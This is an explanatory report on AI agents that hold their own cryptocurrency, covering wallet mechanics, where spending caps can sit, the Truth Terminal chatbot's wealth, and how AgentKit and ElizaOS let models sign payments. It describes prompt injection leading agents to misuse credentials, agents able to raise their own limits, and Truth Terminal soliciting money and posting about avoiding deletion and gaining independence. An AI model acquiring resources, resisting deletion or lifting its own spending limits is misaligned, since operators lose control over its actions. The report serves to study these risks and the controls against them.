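# AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency, and what can still cap their wealth

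## How a cryptocurrency wallet works and where a spending cap can sit

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together without a bank. Bitcoin was the first, and Ethereum later added smart contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger. In recent years, developers have connected these networks to AI agents, programs built on a language model that plan a series of steps and carry them out with software tools, and have enabled some of these agents to make payments. A bank can refuse an agent's payment or close the account it uses, but an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet may not depend on any company that can do this. This raises the question of what, if anything, can limit the money it spends or accumulates.

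*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, calls a program an autonomous financial agent if it keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions by itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges or other agents. This definition excludes assistants that wait for a person to confirm every trade and older trading bots that follow fixed rules, but it includes agents whose money is held by a company that can refuse their transactions. Whether a company has that power depends on who holds the private key, the secret number needed to spend the money.

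### One payment, step by step

Ethereum serves as the example; other networks use different formats but the same sequence of key, signature and check. The sequence begins before there is any account. Wallet software picks a random 256-bit number, which programmers write as 64 hexadecimal characters. This is the private key. From it the software computes a public key by multiplying a fixed, publicly known point G on a particular elliptic curve by the private key k:

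K = k × G

A computer can calculate K from k in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate k from K. The software then puts the public key through a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. It keeps the last 20 bytes of that string and writes "0x" in front. The result is the 42-character address, which the owner can give to anyone who wants to pay.

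Creating an account can be done on one machine with no internet connection, and it costs nothing, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's developer documentation. No office issues addresses or needs to, because there are 2^160 possible ones (about 1.5 × 10^48), so two random keys will in practice never lead to the same address. A program can open an account as easily as a person can, because no step calls for a name or a document. *Transactions*, from the same documentation, still describes this type of account as one that a human manages, but the protocol doesn't test for that. A program can also make as many of these accounts as it wants, as Oettler notes in *Externally Owned Accounts (EOA)*, a university course text, which matters for any rule that applies to one address at a time.

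To pay someone 1 ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, the program fills in a short form with the sender's address, the recipient's address, the amount, a counter that numbers the sender's transactions, the most it will pay in fees, and an optional field for data. Ethereum charges for computation in units of "gas", and a simple transfer uses 21,000 of them. At the price in the documentation's worked example, 200 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit, the fee is 21,000 × 200 = 4.2 million gwei, or 0.0042 ETH. The sender's account falls by 1.0042 ETH and the recipient's rises by 1. The protocol destroys 0.00399 ETH of the fee, and the other 0.00021 ETH goes as a tip to the validator, the participant whose computer adds the payment to the ledger. An account that holds other tokens but no ether therefore can't move them until somebody covers the fee.

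The wallet then uses the private key to sign the contents of the form. From the signature and the contents, any computer can work out which public key, and so which address, signed the payment. If a stranger alters the amount or the recipient, the check fails. The signature proves only that someone or something with the private key approved this exact payment, and the form doesn't require a name.

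The signed transaction goes out to the network's computers, called nodes, and each one tests it before passing it on. According to the security firm Cyfrin, the nodes check for a valid signature and a balance large enough to cover the amount plus the maximum fee. *Transaction Lifecycle*, the documentation of a different blockchain, Avalanche, gives the example of a payment of 10 AVAX, that network's currency. The signature must match the public key, the account must have at least 10.01 AVAX, the counter must be at the right number, and the format must be correct. The nodes don't check who the sender is. On Ethereum, a transaction that passes waits in a pool until a validator includes it in a block. The protocol selects a validator every 12 seconds. A validator could leave out an address it disliked, but the payment would then wait for another validator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen,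 Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from a university research initiative on cryptocurrencies, describes this as censorship resistance "in principle", since it depends on hostile parties controlling only some of the validators.

After a while the block becomes "finalized", and from then on changing it would take an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars. A bank can reverse a transfer because it keeps the accounts and settles disputes between customers. *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto's 2008 paper that introduced the first cryptocurrency, proposed direct payments between parties to remove the need for that third party. If an agent pays the wrong address, or somebody tricks it into paying a thief, the money comes back only if the recipient sends it. The main dollar stablecoins are a large exception, because the companies that issue them, Circle and Tether, can freeze them.

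### What it means to hold the key

Cryptocurrency stays on the ledger, even when people speak of it as being "in" a wallet. The wallet is the application that stores the keys and puts together the transactions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's December 2025 bulletin, *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, defines custody as how and where a person stores and accesses crypto assets. With a custodial wallet, a company holds the key and signs on the customer's behalf. With self-custody, the user holds the key, or the agent does in the cases this report covers, and no company can block a signature.

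Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, compares a private key with the credentials that programs ordinarily use to reach a web service. These credentials usually cover a narrow set of actions, and the service can cancel them. A private key is a bearer asset, so whoever has it controls everything at the address, and nobody can revoke it. An owner who learns that a key has leaked can protect the funds only by moving them to a new address before the thief takes them.

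Keys are also easy to copy, and a copy leaves no trace. The law firm King & Spalding noted this as a problem for brokers, who under US rules have to show that they have exclusive control of their customers' assets: once anyone has duplicated a key, for whatever reason, a broker can no longer ensure that its control is exclusive. The same difficulty affects any claim that an AI agent "owns" its wallet. Somebody set the agent up, and if that person generated the key, or can read the memory of the computer on which the agent runs, then that person can spend the money too. (Some developers try to rule this out by creating the key inside an enclave, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read.)

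### Where a limit can sit

In the most familiar arrangement, a custodian company holds the key and enforces the limit on its server, and the agent has only a login for requesting payments. Before signing a payment, the company's software can check it against a per-payment limit, a daily total or a list of approved recipients. The company can change these rules at the customer's request or against the customer's wishes, and a court can order it to. The agent cannot get around the rules because it never has the key. The company could, because the blockchain would accept any payment it signed. Law, contract and internal procedure restrain the company, but they would not stop a thief who broke into its systems.

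A limit can also rest with a co-signer, which must approve each payment but cannot make one alone. In a multi-signature account, the ledger requires, for example, two valid signatures out of three. Multi-party signing gets a similar result with a single key, split into shares that the participants use jointly, so that none of them ever has the whole key. The co-signer may be a person, but for an agent that pays many times an hour it is more likely a policy engine, a program that contributes its share only when a transaction meets the rules. Whoever administers the policy engine can change the limit, and anyone who can gather enough signatures or shares can ignore it. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, for example, an operator with two of the shares can pay without the co-signer's approval. Mao and colleagues note that such schemes add delay and may not suit agents that trade at high frequency.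 If the co-signer goes out of business and its share is lost, nobody can move the money unless the remaining shares meet the threshold.

Smart contract accounts put the rule on the blockchain itself. Such an account has no private key and is controlled by a program that can act only in response to a transaction from outside. The agent signs a request with its own key, and the program checks the request against its rules before paying. The agent's key can be a session key, which has much narrower powers than the owner's. Chainlink's *Account Abstraction and ERC-4337 Smart Accounts* gives the example of a computer game in which the player approves a set of actions in advance, for a limited time or up to a maximum spend, and then plays without confirming each move. An agent's owner could similarly let it spend up to 50 dollars a day for one month, payable only to a particular data service. If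 the agent requests 60 dollars, every node runs the same code and rejects the payment. The agent can't get around the cap by persuading an employee or breaking into a server, because the cap doesn't depend on either.

The strength of that limit depends on who holds the owner's key. The program's code stays fixed once it is on the ledger, but the limit is normally a stored number that the code lets the owner change. The owner can therefore raise the limit or go past it, while the holder of a session key can do neither. If the agent has the owner's key too, it can remove the limit by signing the right message. A mistake in the code can also let strangers bypass the limit, and Algithami puts past losses from flawed smart contracts in the billions of dollars.

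Since a 2025 change to Ethereum called EIP-7702, an ordinary account with a private key can borrow the code of a smart contract, including features such as spending limits. This protection is easy to overestimate, because the original key still works and an agent that holds it can sign transactions that bypass the borrowed rules. The wallet maker Safe, which builds smart contract accounts and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, stressed in *EIP-7702*, before the change took effect, that this key "still holds full authority to sign transactions". There are proposals to close this gap. One, which the software vendor Etherspot described in 2026, would allow accounts that provably never had an original private key.

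A plain-key account that has borrowed no code cannot enforce a spending cap. The Ethereum software company Consensys explains that such accounts cannot include logic like approvals or spending limits. Anyone with the key can therefore spend the whole balance in one transaction. An operator can write "never spend more than 100 dollars" into the agent's instructions, or add a check to the software around the model, but the network enforces neither, and a language model can be persuaded to ignore its instructions. Mao and colleagues warn that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text the agent will read, such as a news item or even the name of a token, can lead an agent to misuse its credentials or give them away. Allen and colleagues conclude more generally that defences inside the model will prove inadequate as agents gain access to infrastructure, and that limits belong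 in the system around the model.

One survey recommends two kinds of control for agents on blockchains. Spending caps and rate limits apply before any harm occurs, while circuit breakers suspend an agent's permissions once its spending suddenly speeds up or departs from what its operator declared. A custodian, a co-signer or a contract has to enforce either kind. A cap of 100 dollars per payment with no daily limit still allows a thousand such payments, and a daily limit low enough to be safe may stop the agent from doing the job its operator gave it.

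A spending limit restricts how much can leave a wallet per payment or per period, whereas a holding cap would restrict how much an agent may own in total. A custodian can impose a holding cap on the accounts it administers. In self-custody, however, a transfer generally needs only the sender's signature and one party can control any number of addresses, so an agent can accumulate money without breaking any rule.

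### Three questions for every case

Descriptions of agents with wallets tend to treat technically different arrangements as the same, and "the AI has its own money" can refer to any of those described above. Readers can tell them apart by asking three questions.

Anyone who has a copy of the wallet's key, or the means to make one, could use it. Besides the agent, that may include the operator, a hosting company or a wallet provider. Often the public evidence shows only that a payment carried a valid signature, so an outsider has to rely on the operator's account of what produced it.

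Describing the limit on an agent's key means saying where the limit sat and who could raise it. Several well-known agents had no limit on their keys.

Even the owner of a plain-key account has to deal with others to buy much, and outside parties could still stop the money without the private key. Allen and colleagues observe that financial regulation has applied mainly at the points where people change cryptocurrency into ordinary money and back. Exchanges, which operate at those points, can turn a customer away. Stablecoin issuers can freeze balances, and courts can give orders to any person or company they can reach.

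## Truth Terminal: a chatbot's fortune in a wallet its creator controlled

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that began posting on the social network X in 2024. That October, strangers sent it large amounts of memecoins, which are tokens with no claim on any asset or income and whose price depends on attention. Crypto news sites started to call it the first AI millionaire. Its creator, a New Zealand designer named Andy Ayrey, said at the time that he managed the wallet himself. Published accounts disagree about how much of the work Ayrey did, though in the popular version of the story the AI got rich on its own.

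### The first $50,000

In early 2024 Ayrey held long conversations with Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. He then connected two copies so that they talked to each other without him, and put the results on a website, Infinite Backrooms. Mike Solana's *Slop World*, a March 2025 article in the newsletter Pirate Wires for which Ayrey gave an interview, reports 9,000 conversations. In one of them the copies invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene image that shock sites made famous in the web's early years.

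Ayrey next made a model of his own by fine-tuning Llama 70B, which anyone can download. This meant training it further on a small collection of texts he had chosen, perhaps 500 megabytes, he told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project. He had wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude forever. Because of a mistake in his code, the training data consisted mostly of moments when something he said had made Claude refuse, and the resulting model was crude, funny and fixated on goatse. It also produced text about not wanting to be deleted. Ayrey gave it an X account in July 2024, according to *Slop World*, though The Information dates the model's release to the spring.

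Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the account's first followers. *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion ...*, by the journalist Marlon Ettinger, describes their exchange that July. The bot posted that it and Andreessen were discussing whether he would buy and release it. Andreessen asked if a grant would do instead. The bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for more fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen accepted the terms, offered a single payment of $50,000 and asked for a bitcoin address.

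Ayrey then had to step in, and accounts differ on what he did. Moneycessity's newsletter *This AI just changed investing forever* quotes his comment beneath the bot's post, in which he confirmed that the address was real but admitted trimming a stray word, "reflections", from the end of it. An Argentine news column, MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, instead reports that the bot made up an address, and that Ayrey created a genuine wallet, connected it to the bot's system and corrected the post before Andreessen could pay. If Andreessen had paid an invented address, the money would have been lost, because nobody would have had the private key.

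The grant was 0.86643115 bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that Ayrey confirmed its arrival and that Conor Grogan, an employee of the exchange Coinbase, offered to help the bot generate a secure wallet. Ettinger wrote that Andreessen had sent the money "to the bot—or to Ayrey", because nobody outside could see how, or whether, the bot interacted with the wallet. Whoever controlled it soon passed most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. MDZ says that the first expense was $1,000 paid to Ayrey for access to an image-generation service. If that is right, the payment is the closest thing in the case to a purchase by the bot, though Ayrey had also set up the wallet.

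### GOAT and the gifts that followed

Truth Terminal kept posting about goatse, including a new species of it called "Goatseus Maximus", which it promised to keep writing about until it existed. In October 2024 an anonymous developer used pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain, to create a memecoin with that name and the ticker GOAT, then brought it to the bot's attention on X. The bot endorsed the coin and went on promoting it. The Information compares these posts to a boiler-room stock trader's pitch and says that Ayrey did not prompt them. Andreessen denied any connection to the coin.

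CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* records a rise in GOAT's price from a low of $0.0000195 on 10 October 2024 to a peak of $1.36 on 17 November. There are almost exactly a billion GOAT, so the market capitalization (the price of the latest trade multiplied by the number of tokens) was about $1.36 billion at the peak.

The bot's share of this came as gifts. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), from a company that traces blockchain transactions, says that an X user prompted the bot to create a wallet on Solana and that people quickly sent tokens there. On 15 October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT worth about $635,000, and other coins brought the total to about $656,000. According to Arkham, the bot relied on human intermediaries to create the wallet. MDZ reports that Ayrey created it and published the address, and that this time he gave the bot no access.

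A viral post that week put the AI's wealth at $150 million, which was the market capitalization of GOAT, a token mostly owned by other people. The bot owned 1.93 million of the billion tokens, or 0.19 percent, worth about $290,000 at that valuation. Ettinger quotes a sceptic who put the wallet at $300,000 and pointed out that none of it was profit from investing Andreessen's grant.

Once the wallet's address was public, anybody with a coin to sell had a reason to send it some, because people who looked up the wallet on the ledger would see the name of each donated token. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* compared the wallet to a billboard. Less than two weeks after GOAT's launch, it contained over 300 kinds of token, most of them without real value. Some fans found a passage in the Infinite Backrooms logs in which one of the Claude copies outlined a coin named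 SCOOP. They launched the coin and sent the bot half of the supply, as the passage specified, and this was briefly the wallet's largest holding. Another gift, of a coin named Fartcoin, grew from about $40,000 to $25 million on paper, according to CoinGape's *Truth Terminal’s Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings*, which used Arkham's data. By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 tokens with a combined quoted value of $43 million, according to Vasileva (2025), *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*.

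The published estimates vary with the day, and also with what the writer chose to count:

| Date | What the estimate covers | Quoted value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Andreessen's bitcoin | $50,000 | Ettinger |
| 15 October 2024 | Solana wallet | about $656,000 | Arkham |
| Mid-October 2024 | Solana wallet | just under $500,000 | Ettinger |
| Late October 2024 | SCOOP only | over $7 million, then $4.4 million on the same day | Blockworks |
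| Late 2024 | Fartcoin only | $25 million | CoinGape |
| January 2025 | More than 500 tokens | $43 million | Vasileva |
| At the peak | All tokens | $66 million, with no source given | MDZ |

No one could have refused the gifts, because only the sender has to sign a transfer. A cap on Truth Terminal's holdings would therefore have had to require someone to sell or give away the surplus.

### Who held the key

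On 21 October 2024 Ayrey published a statement, which IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* reproduces in part. He wrote that the wallet was "managed by me" and that he would transfer it to a legal entity, such as a trust, designed to meet the bot's needs. He said he would leave the wallet's holdings unchanged until a transparent system of governance was in place. Blockworks wrote that week that the bot could not yet sign transactions.

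Most of the evidence here is Ayrey's word, but it's fairly good evidence. He denied that the AI controlled its own money, which was the flattering story and the one GOAT buyers wanted to hear. By doing so he took on responsibility for a fortune that later caused him legal and tax problems. The case of the July bitcoin wallet is less clear, since MDZ says that Ayrey connected it to the bot's system. But he had created that wallet too, so he would have had the key whether or not the bot could use it.

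No published account describes a spending limit in the wallet itself. Between October and January the limit was Ayrey's promise, which he alone could change. He also had a personal stake, because people had given him 1.25 million GOAT, worth $490,000 when he disclosed it. He passed some on to friends and AI researchers. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that he did not trade the rest because he thought he knew too much about how the bot worked for it to be fair.

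Sole control of the key also made Ayrey a target. A man in Australia hacked him and, as Ayrey told it, cheated buyers with worthless tokens and lost the money in online casinos. *Slop World* mentions no theft from the bot's wallet, but a thief who found the private key among Ayrey's files could have emptied it without dealing with the bot.

### Who chose the posts

The bot's posts moved the price of GOAT, and so the value of its own wallet. Whoever controlled the posts therefore had some control over the fortune, and the sources conflict on who that was.

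In October 2024 Ayrey said that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not insert messages into its prompts. According to Ettinger, he had the log-in details for its account, but he said that he never posted from it and had deleted only two posts, both showing the goatse image. Other statements, most of them also Ayrey's, suggest much more intervention. Explaining how the bot worked, he told Agnew, "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions". In *Slop World* he mentions that he doesn't let the bot tweet some things, and the article says that he eventually built a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto accounts.

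These accounts may be compatible. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, and each continuation is called a branch. The model could have written every word while Ayrey chose which branches the public saw, and the filter seems to date from after the rush of memecoins. But selection alone can change what a Twitter account posts. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of drafts mention a certain coin and a person reads 20 drafts before choosing one. The chance that at least one mentions the coin is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, so someone who wanted to promote the coin could do so in most posts without writing anything. There's no evidence that Ayrey did this with GOAT. But because selection can have this effect, the claim that "it writes all its own tweets", even if true, doesn't establish how much of the published character came from the model rather than its editor.

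On 20 October the bot misspelled "groups" as "grouops", and many followers decided that a human must have typed it. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reported that GOAT then fell by nearly 60 percent, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. At those prices, the bot's 1.93 million GOAT was worth about $405,000 and then about $753,000. Ayrey said the bot's spelling got worse as it read more of X in a session, because it began to imitate what it saw. This is plausible, since language models reproduce patterns in their input, but one misspelling is weak evidence either way. BeInCrypto later noted that outsiders had no technical means of checking whether the system ran by itself.

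Strangers could also influence the posts. *Slop World* reports that the bot once tweeted about a token because another account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. The bot had no access to the key, so such a threat could only win publicity. If the bot had been able to sign transactions, the account could have asked for the bot's tokens.

### The foundation

The legal entity Ayrey had promised was established in January 2025. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes a foundation that manages the bot's wallet and intellectual property, with a finance committee and plans for a council. The foundation can hire staff, make grants and buy equipment such as processors for running AI models. MDZ gives its name as Truth Collective and calls it a non-profit.

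Part of the motive was practical. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reported that Ayrey found, after a review, that he was legally responsible for the wallet, the intellectual property and the management of the bot. Vasileva adds that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey a very large tax bill based on their paper value. For example, if a tax office treated a gift of tokens as income at the quoted price on the day it arrived, and the rate were 30 percent, a gift quoted at $7 million would bring a bill of $2.1 million, payable in ordinary money, even if the tokens lost most of their value before anyone could sell them.

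Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution and said that he wanted Truth Terminal to become a "sovereign, independent entity" and a healthy precedent for "all synthetic life". *Slop World* describes the arrangement as a way for the AI to enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, and as a step towards legal personhood. The bot had been asking for something like this from the start, and had posted about buying its own servers so that it could be independent. MDZ calls it a legal prisoner, a millionaire that cannot spend a cent because no legal system has a way to deal with an AI that wants to be free.

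The bot's posts about wanting freedom are weak evidence that it wants freedom. Ayrey had trained it on his own late-night conversations with Claude, which were largely about self-awareness and consciousness, so it would probably write such posts whether or not it had any such wish. Ayrey told Agnew that people risk treating such systems as though they had a soul, when they are "speaking to a mirror of sorts". He also said that the bot speaks like a teenage boy but reasons like a toddler. According to *Slop World*, he treated it as sovereign partly on principle and partly because he was "committed to the bit".

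The arrangement is legally conventional. People run the foundation and sign for it, so a court or tax office that wants something from the wallet can contact them. The bot has offered several times to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, but it has no way to do so.

Ayrey and the foundation's finance committee decided what to do with the Fartcoin. In early January they discussed how to manage the holdings without disturbing the market. They accepted an anonymous offer to buy part of the Fartcoin over the counter, meaning in a private deal outside any exchange, and completed the sale on 21 January. About 15 million tokens left the wallet. Another 5.1 million, worth $7.41 million, went to a new address (Vasileva's text says 5.1 billion tokens, but only 5.1 million fits the dollar figure). Part of the proceeds went into GOAT.

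Ayrey had promised to leave the holdings alone until there was transparent governance. It is debatable whether a sale to an unnamed buyer, announced afterwards, met that standard. The sale added to suspicion on X that the bot had never been autonomous. Vasileva concluded more broadly that humans control the wallets of all AI agents. That was true of Truth Terminal, but not of every agent since, because some developers have tried to seal the key in an enclave.

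### What the tokens would have fetched

Vasileva writes that the bot's tokens could not be readily sold without killing the projects behind them. The reason is mostly arithmetic.

Many memecoins trade in a pool, a program on the blockchain that holds a stock of the token and a stock of something more widely accepted, which I'll treat here as dollars for simplicity. In the usual design, the constant-product pool, each trade must leave the product of the two stocks unchanged. If the pool has x tokens and y dollars, the quoted price is y/x. A seller who adds d tokens receives an amount r such that

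(x + d)(y − r) = xy

and solving for r gives

r = y·d/(x + d)

If a pool holds 50 million tokens and $5 million, the quoted price is $0.10, and a wallet with another 50 million tokens appears to be worth $5 million. Selling all of them brings in $5 million × 50/(50 + 50), or $2.5 million. Afterwards the pool holds 100 million tokens and $2.5 million, and the price is $0.025, a quarter of what it was.

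The seller receives a fraction x/(x + d) of the quoted value, which depends on the size of the holding relative to the pool's stock of tokens. Selling tokens equal to 1 percent of that stock brings in 99 percent of their quoted value, while selling nine times the stock brings in 10 percent. No sale can bring in more than the y dollars in the pool.

SCOOP is an extreme case because the bot received half of all the tokens. The pool could have held at most the other half, so x was no larger than d, and selling the whole gift would have brought at most half its quoted value. The proceeds would have been lower still because speculators held some of the remaining tokens. If the pool had held a tenth of the supply, the gift would have sold for 10/(10 + 50), or one sixth, of its quoted value, which is about $730,000 instead of $4.4 million.

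The formula leaves out trading fees and any new buyers who arrive during the sale. A seller can get more by selling in small portions and letting demand recover in between. This was harder for Truth Terminal than for most holders, because anyone could watch its wallet on the public ledger, and the coins were valuable largely because of their association with the bot, so if it sold, other holders had a reason to sell too.

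A private deal avoids the pool, but the buyer takes on the same problem and has to be compensated for it. At the $1.45 that Vasileva quotes two days after the sale, 15 million Fartcoin were worth about $21.8 million on paper. Neither Vasileva nor ChainCatcher reports what the buyer paid. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the market price, and a buyer who accepts that restriction will ordinarily want a discount.

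Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* listed GOAT at $0.0138 on 12 August 2026, about 99 percent below its November 2024 peak, with a market capitalization of $13.8 million. Vasileva reported in January 2025 that the bot had around 0.5 percent of the supply, or 5 million GOAT. If the foundation has kept those tokens, they were worth about $69,000 at that quoted price, compared with $6.8 million at the peak.

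Selling them would still move the market. When GOAT's price was about $0.010 and its market capitalization $10.15 million, Solana Compass put the available liquidity at $523,000. If this counts both sides of a single pool, as such figures usually do, the pool held about $261,000 and 26 million tokens. Selling five million GOAT into it, quoted at $51,000, would have brought about $42,500 and lowered the price by roughly 30 percent. GOAT also trades on company-run exchanges, but they add only modest demand. The busiest handled about $69,000 of GOAT in a day, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*.

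Andreessen's $50,000 in bitcoin was the smallest of the well-known gifts to Truth Terminal, but of everything people gave it, the bitcoin was closest to its face value in spendable money. Bitcoin trades in such volume that a sale of that size barely affects the price.

### Whether this was an AI gathering resources

The viral post and others like it presented the case as an early example of a scenario AI risk researchers have long described, in which a system persuades people to give it money and other means to act. Ettinger recalls a related proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, that a modern Turing test should ask whether an AI can make a million dollars.

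This view has some support. The bot asked Andreessen for money, named the amounts and got it. In a conversation from around that time, which Ettinger quotes, it listed a token launch to raise $5 million among its goals. Three months later there was a token, and the bot promoted it. Ayrey says that the model "has persuaded me" to act on its behalf, through its humour and the stickiness of its ideas, and that this is how its X account and the tools he built for it came about.

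Sceptics reply that the money has a simpler explanation. The Substack newsletter amistrongeryet called the episode a story about crypto, and Ettinger's sceptic wrote that the AI had not planned anything or manipulated anyone. I find this convincing for the memecoins. The donors sent tokens that cost them little to advertise them, and would probably have done the same for any account with as many followers and a public address. The bot's list of goals also included making weird movies and planting forests, and no one has reported steps towards either. Andreessen's grant is better evidence of persuasion, though he knew there was a person behind the bot, and The Information saw the gift as an apparent attempt to fund Ayrey's project.

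The case is reasonable evidence that a language model's output can attract money from strangers, but it doesn't show how an AI would spend a fortune, because Ayrey, and later the foundation, controlled the money. That safeguard depended on the person with the key being willing to refuse a system he described as persuasive. In October 2024 Ayrey refused the main request, which was to let Truth Terminal make its own transactions. Many people wanted this, though the request came more from the crypto industry than from the bot. Ayrey acknowledged the "strong pull" but said he thought this was the least interesting part of the project. Blockworks disagreed, and wrote that the pivotal moment would come if the bot ever became able to sign its own transactions.

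## AgentKit and ElizaOS: software that lets a language model sign payments

Ayrey would not let Truth Terminal make its own transactions, but other developers were happy to give their agents that power, and free software soon did much of the work for them. The American exchange Coinbase launched AgentKit on 8 November 2024. Coinbase's *Introducing AgentKit* (2024) presented it as a way to build agents that can do anything from basic payments to complex interactions with smart contracts. ElizaOS, an open-source framework written in TypeScript, became popular with crypto developers at about the same time. Both connect a language model to a wallet, but they keep the key in different places, which affects who can take away the agent's power to make transactions.

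### From a sentence to a signature

A language model only produces text, so it can't sign anything. A framework describes a set of functions to the model, such as "transfer" or "get balance", and asks it to request one when needed with a reply in a fixed format, called a tool call. Ordinary code reads the reply, builds the transaction, has it signed and sends it to the network. Coinbase's *Architecture Explained* divides the work between action providers, which supply the functions, and wallet providers, which supply the wallet.

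In the sample code in ElizaOS's *Developer Guide*, there are only a few steps between a message and a payment. When someone writes to an agent, "Send 0.1 ETH to" a certain address, the code first checks that a key is configured. It then gives the model the recent messages and the wallet's balances, and asks it for the amount, recipient, token and blockchain. If the recipient is a properly formed address, the code sends the payment and posts a confirmation.

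That address check catches a garbled address but not a wrong one, and the sample doesn't check the amount. The recipient and the amount therefore depend on how the model interprets the recent messages. On a public channel such as X, strangers write some of those messages, and the model receives them in the same block of text as everyone else's.

AgentKit works in much the same way until the last step, when its default wallet provider sends a request to Coinbase, whose system signs the payment. Neither framework needs to show the private key to the model, so both can avoid a risk described in the documentation of Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. A model could make up a random private key in conversation, but the key would then stay in the conversation's history, where any system that logs or stores the text could leak it.

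### Who has the key, and who can take it away

An AgentKit developer who follows the defaults never handles a private key. According to Coinbase's *Wallet Management*, the program reads an API key, that key's secret and a separate "wallet secret" from its environment variables (settings that the operator stores outside the code). The private key stays in an enclave. Coinbase claims in *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* that nobody, including Coinbase, sees it unencrypted.

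The company calls this wallet non-custodial, which is fair if the word means only that Coinbase can't spend the money. Coinbase can still stop a payment, because it hosts the enclave and a signature depends on its service accepting the request. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* also advertises tools that block transactions. But the same page offers key export, and once an operator has exported the key, anyone holding the copy can sign without going through Coinbase or its blocking tools.

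ElizaOS handles the private key more directly. Its *Overview* lists the key as a required setting, which the operator pastes into the environment variables, and an example configuration in the July 2026 documentation still works this way. An optional mode derives the wallet inside an enclave instead. ElizaOS's *Wallet API* explains that the program can also create keys itself and by default saves them in its own configuration. A request to that interface that includes a confirmation returns the keys in plain text.

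The difference matters most after a break-in. If a thief copies the settings of a default AgentKit program, the operator can cancel the stolen credentials, though the thief may do a lot of damage first. If he copies the settings of an ElizaOS program with a local key, he keeps control of the account, because nobody can cancel a private key. AgentKit users run the same risk if they replace the default with, for example, a Solana wallet whose private key the program reads from its settings.

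If an outsider manipulates the model, the location of the key makes no difference. The thief doesn't need credentials because the agent already has them. The model makes a correctly formatted tool call and the enclave signs it like any other, so only a limit can help.

### Which limits exist before anyone writes one

AgentKit's default functions include transfers, and Coinbase's wallet page mentions no spending limit. The Python version has a different safeguard, which is that a new wallet uses a test network, with play money, until the developer chooses a real network. Operators can set limits in a separate policy engine by writing rules that accept or reject requests by size or destination.

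Coinbase's documentation describes the engine's default in two ways. According to one page, the engine rejects any request that matches no rule. According to another, it rejects such a request only if some rule covers that type of operation, and otherwise accepts it. If the second, more specific version is right, a wallet without any policy signs everything, and an operator who caps only Ethereum transactions leaves Solana transactions unrestricted.

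A stricter limit on one account can also fail because of the order of the rules. For wallets that a program controls through an API key, a project-wide rule takes precedence over a rule for a single account. Suppose the project's policy accepts payments of up to 1 ETH, and the operator gives one risky agent a rule that rejects anything over 0.1 ETH. A request for 0.5 ETH still goes through, because the project's rule matches it first. A program can change these rules through the API only if its key has permission to modify policies, so a careful operator would not give the agent's key that permission.

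"The plugin does not impose spending limits — any action the LLM selects will execute", according to ElizaOS's *EVM Plugin*. The page advises operators to carefully configure the character, the file that describes the agent's personality and goals, which amounts to writing better instructions. It also suggests a dedicated wallet with limited funds, which is the better suggestion because a thief can't take more than the wallet contains.

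Operators who want a real limit can connect ElizaOS to Steward, an outside service that signs on the agent's behalf and can approve, hold or reject each payment. But the interface through which the program sends payments to Steward also accepts changes to Steward's rules. If an agent can reach that part of the interface with the operator's permissions, it can raise its own limit. Operators can also apply "production defaults", under which the program only prepares a trade and a person signs it. By Mao and colleagues' definition, an agent in that mode no longer counts as autonomous.

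ElizaOS seems to be moving towards stricter defaults. The readme for a 2.0 beta of the same wallet plugin describes transfers as "always policy-checked" and offers accounts that enforce spending rules on the blockchain. This contradicts the plugin's documentation page, most likely because the two describe different versions. The readme gives no default spending limit, and a check against an empty policy would not block any transfers.

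| Set-up | Where the key is | Spending limit at the start | Who can cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentKit, default wallet | Enclave hosted by Coinbase | None until the operator writes a policy | The operator, by cancelling the credentials; Coinbase, by declining to sign |
| AgentKit, Solana key | The operator's settings | None | The operator, by stopping the program or moving the funds |
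| ElizaOS, local key | The operator's settings | None in the documented plugin | The operator, by stopping the program or moving the funds |
| ElizaOS with Steward | The Steward service | Whatever rules the operator sets | The operator, or whoever runs Steward |

Coinbase has since released Agentic Wallets, a separate product with limits built in.

### Freysa: an instruction as the only lock

In November 2024 an anonymous team set up a public test of whether instructions could stop an agent from giving away its money. The agent, Freysa, held a pool of ether on Base and was instructed not to release it under any circumstances. Anyone could pay to send it a message. The model answered each message by calling either approveTransfer or rejectTransfer, and an approval paid the whole pool to the sender.

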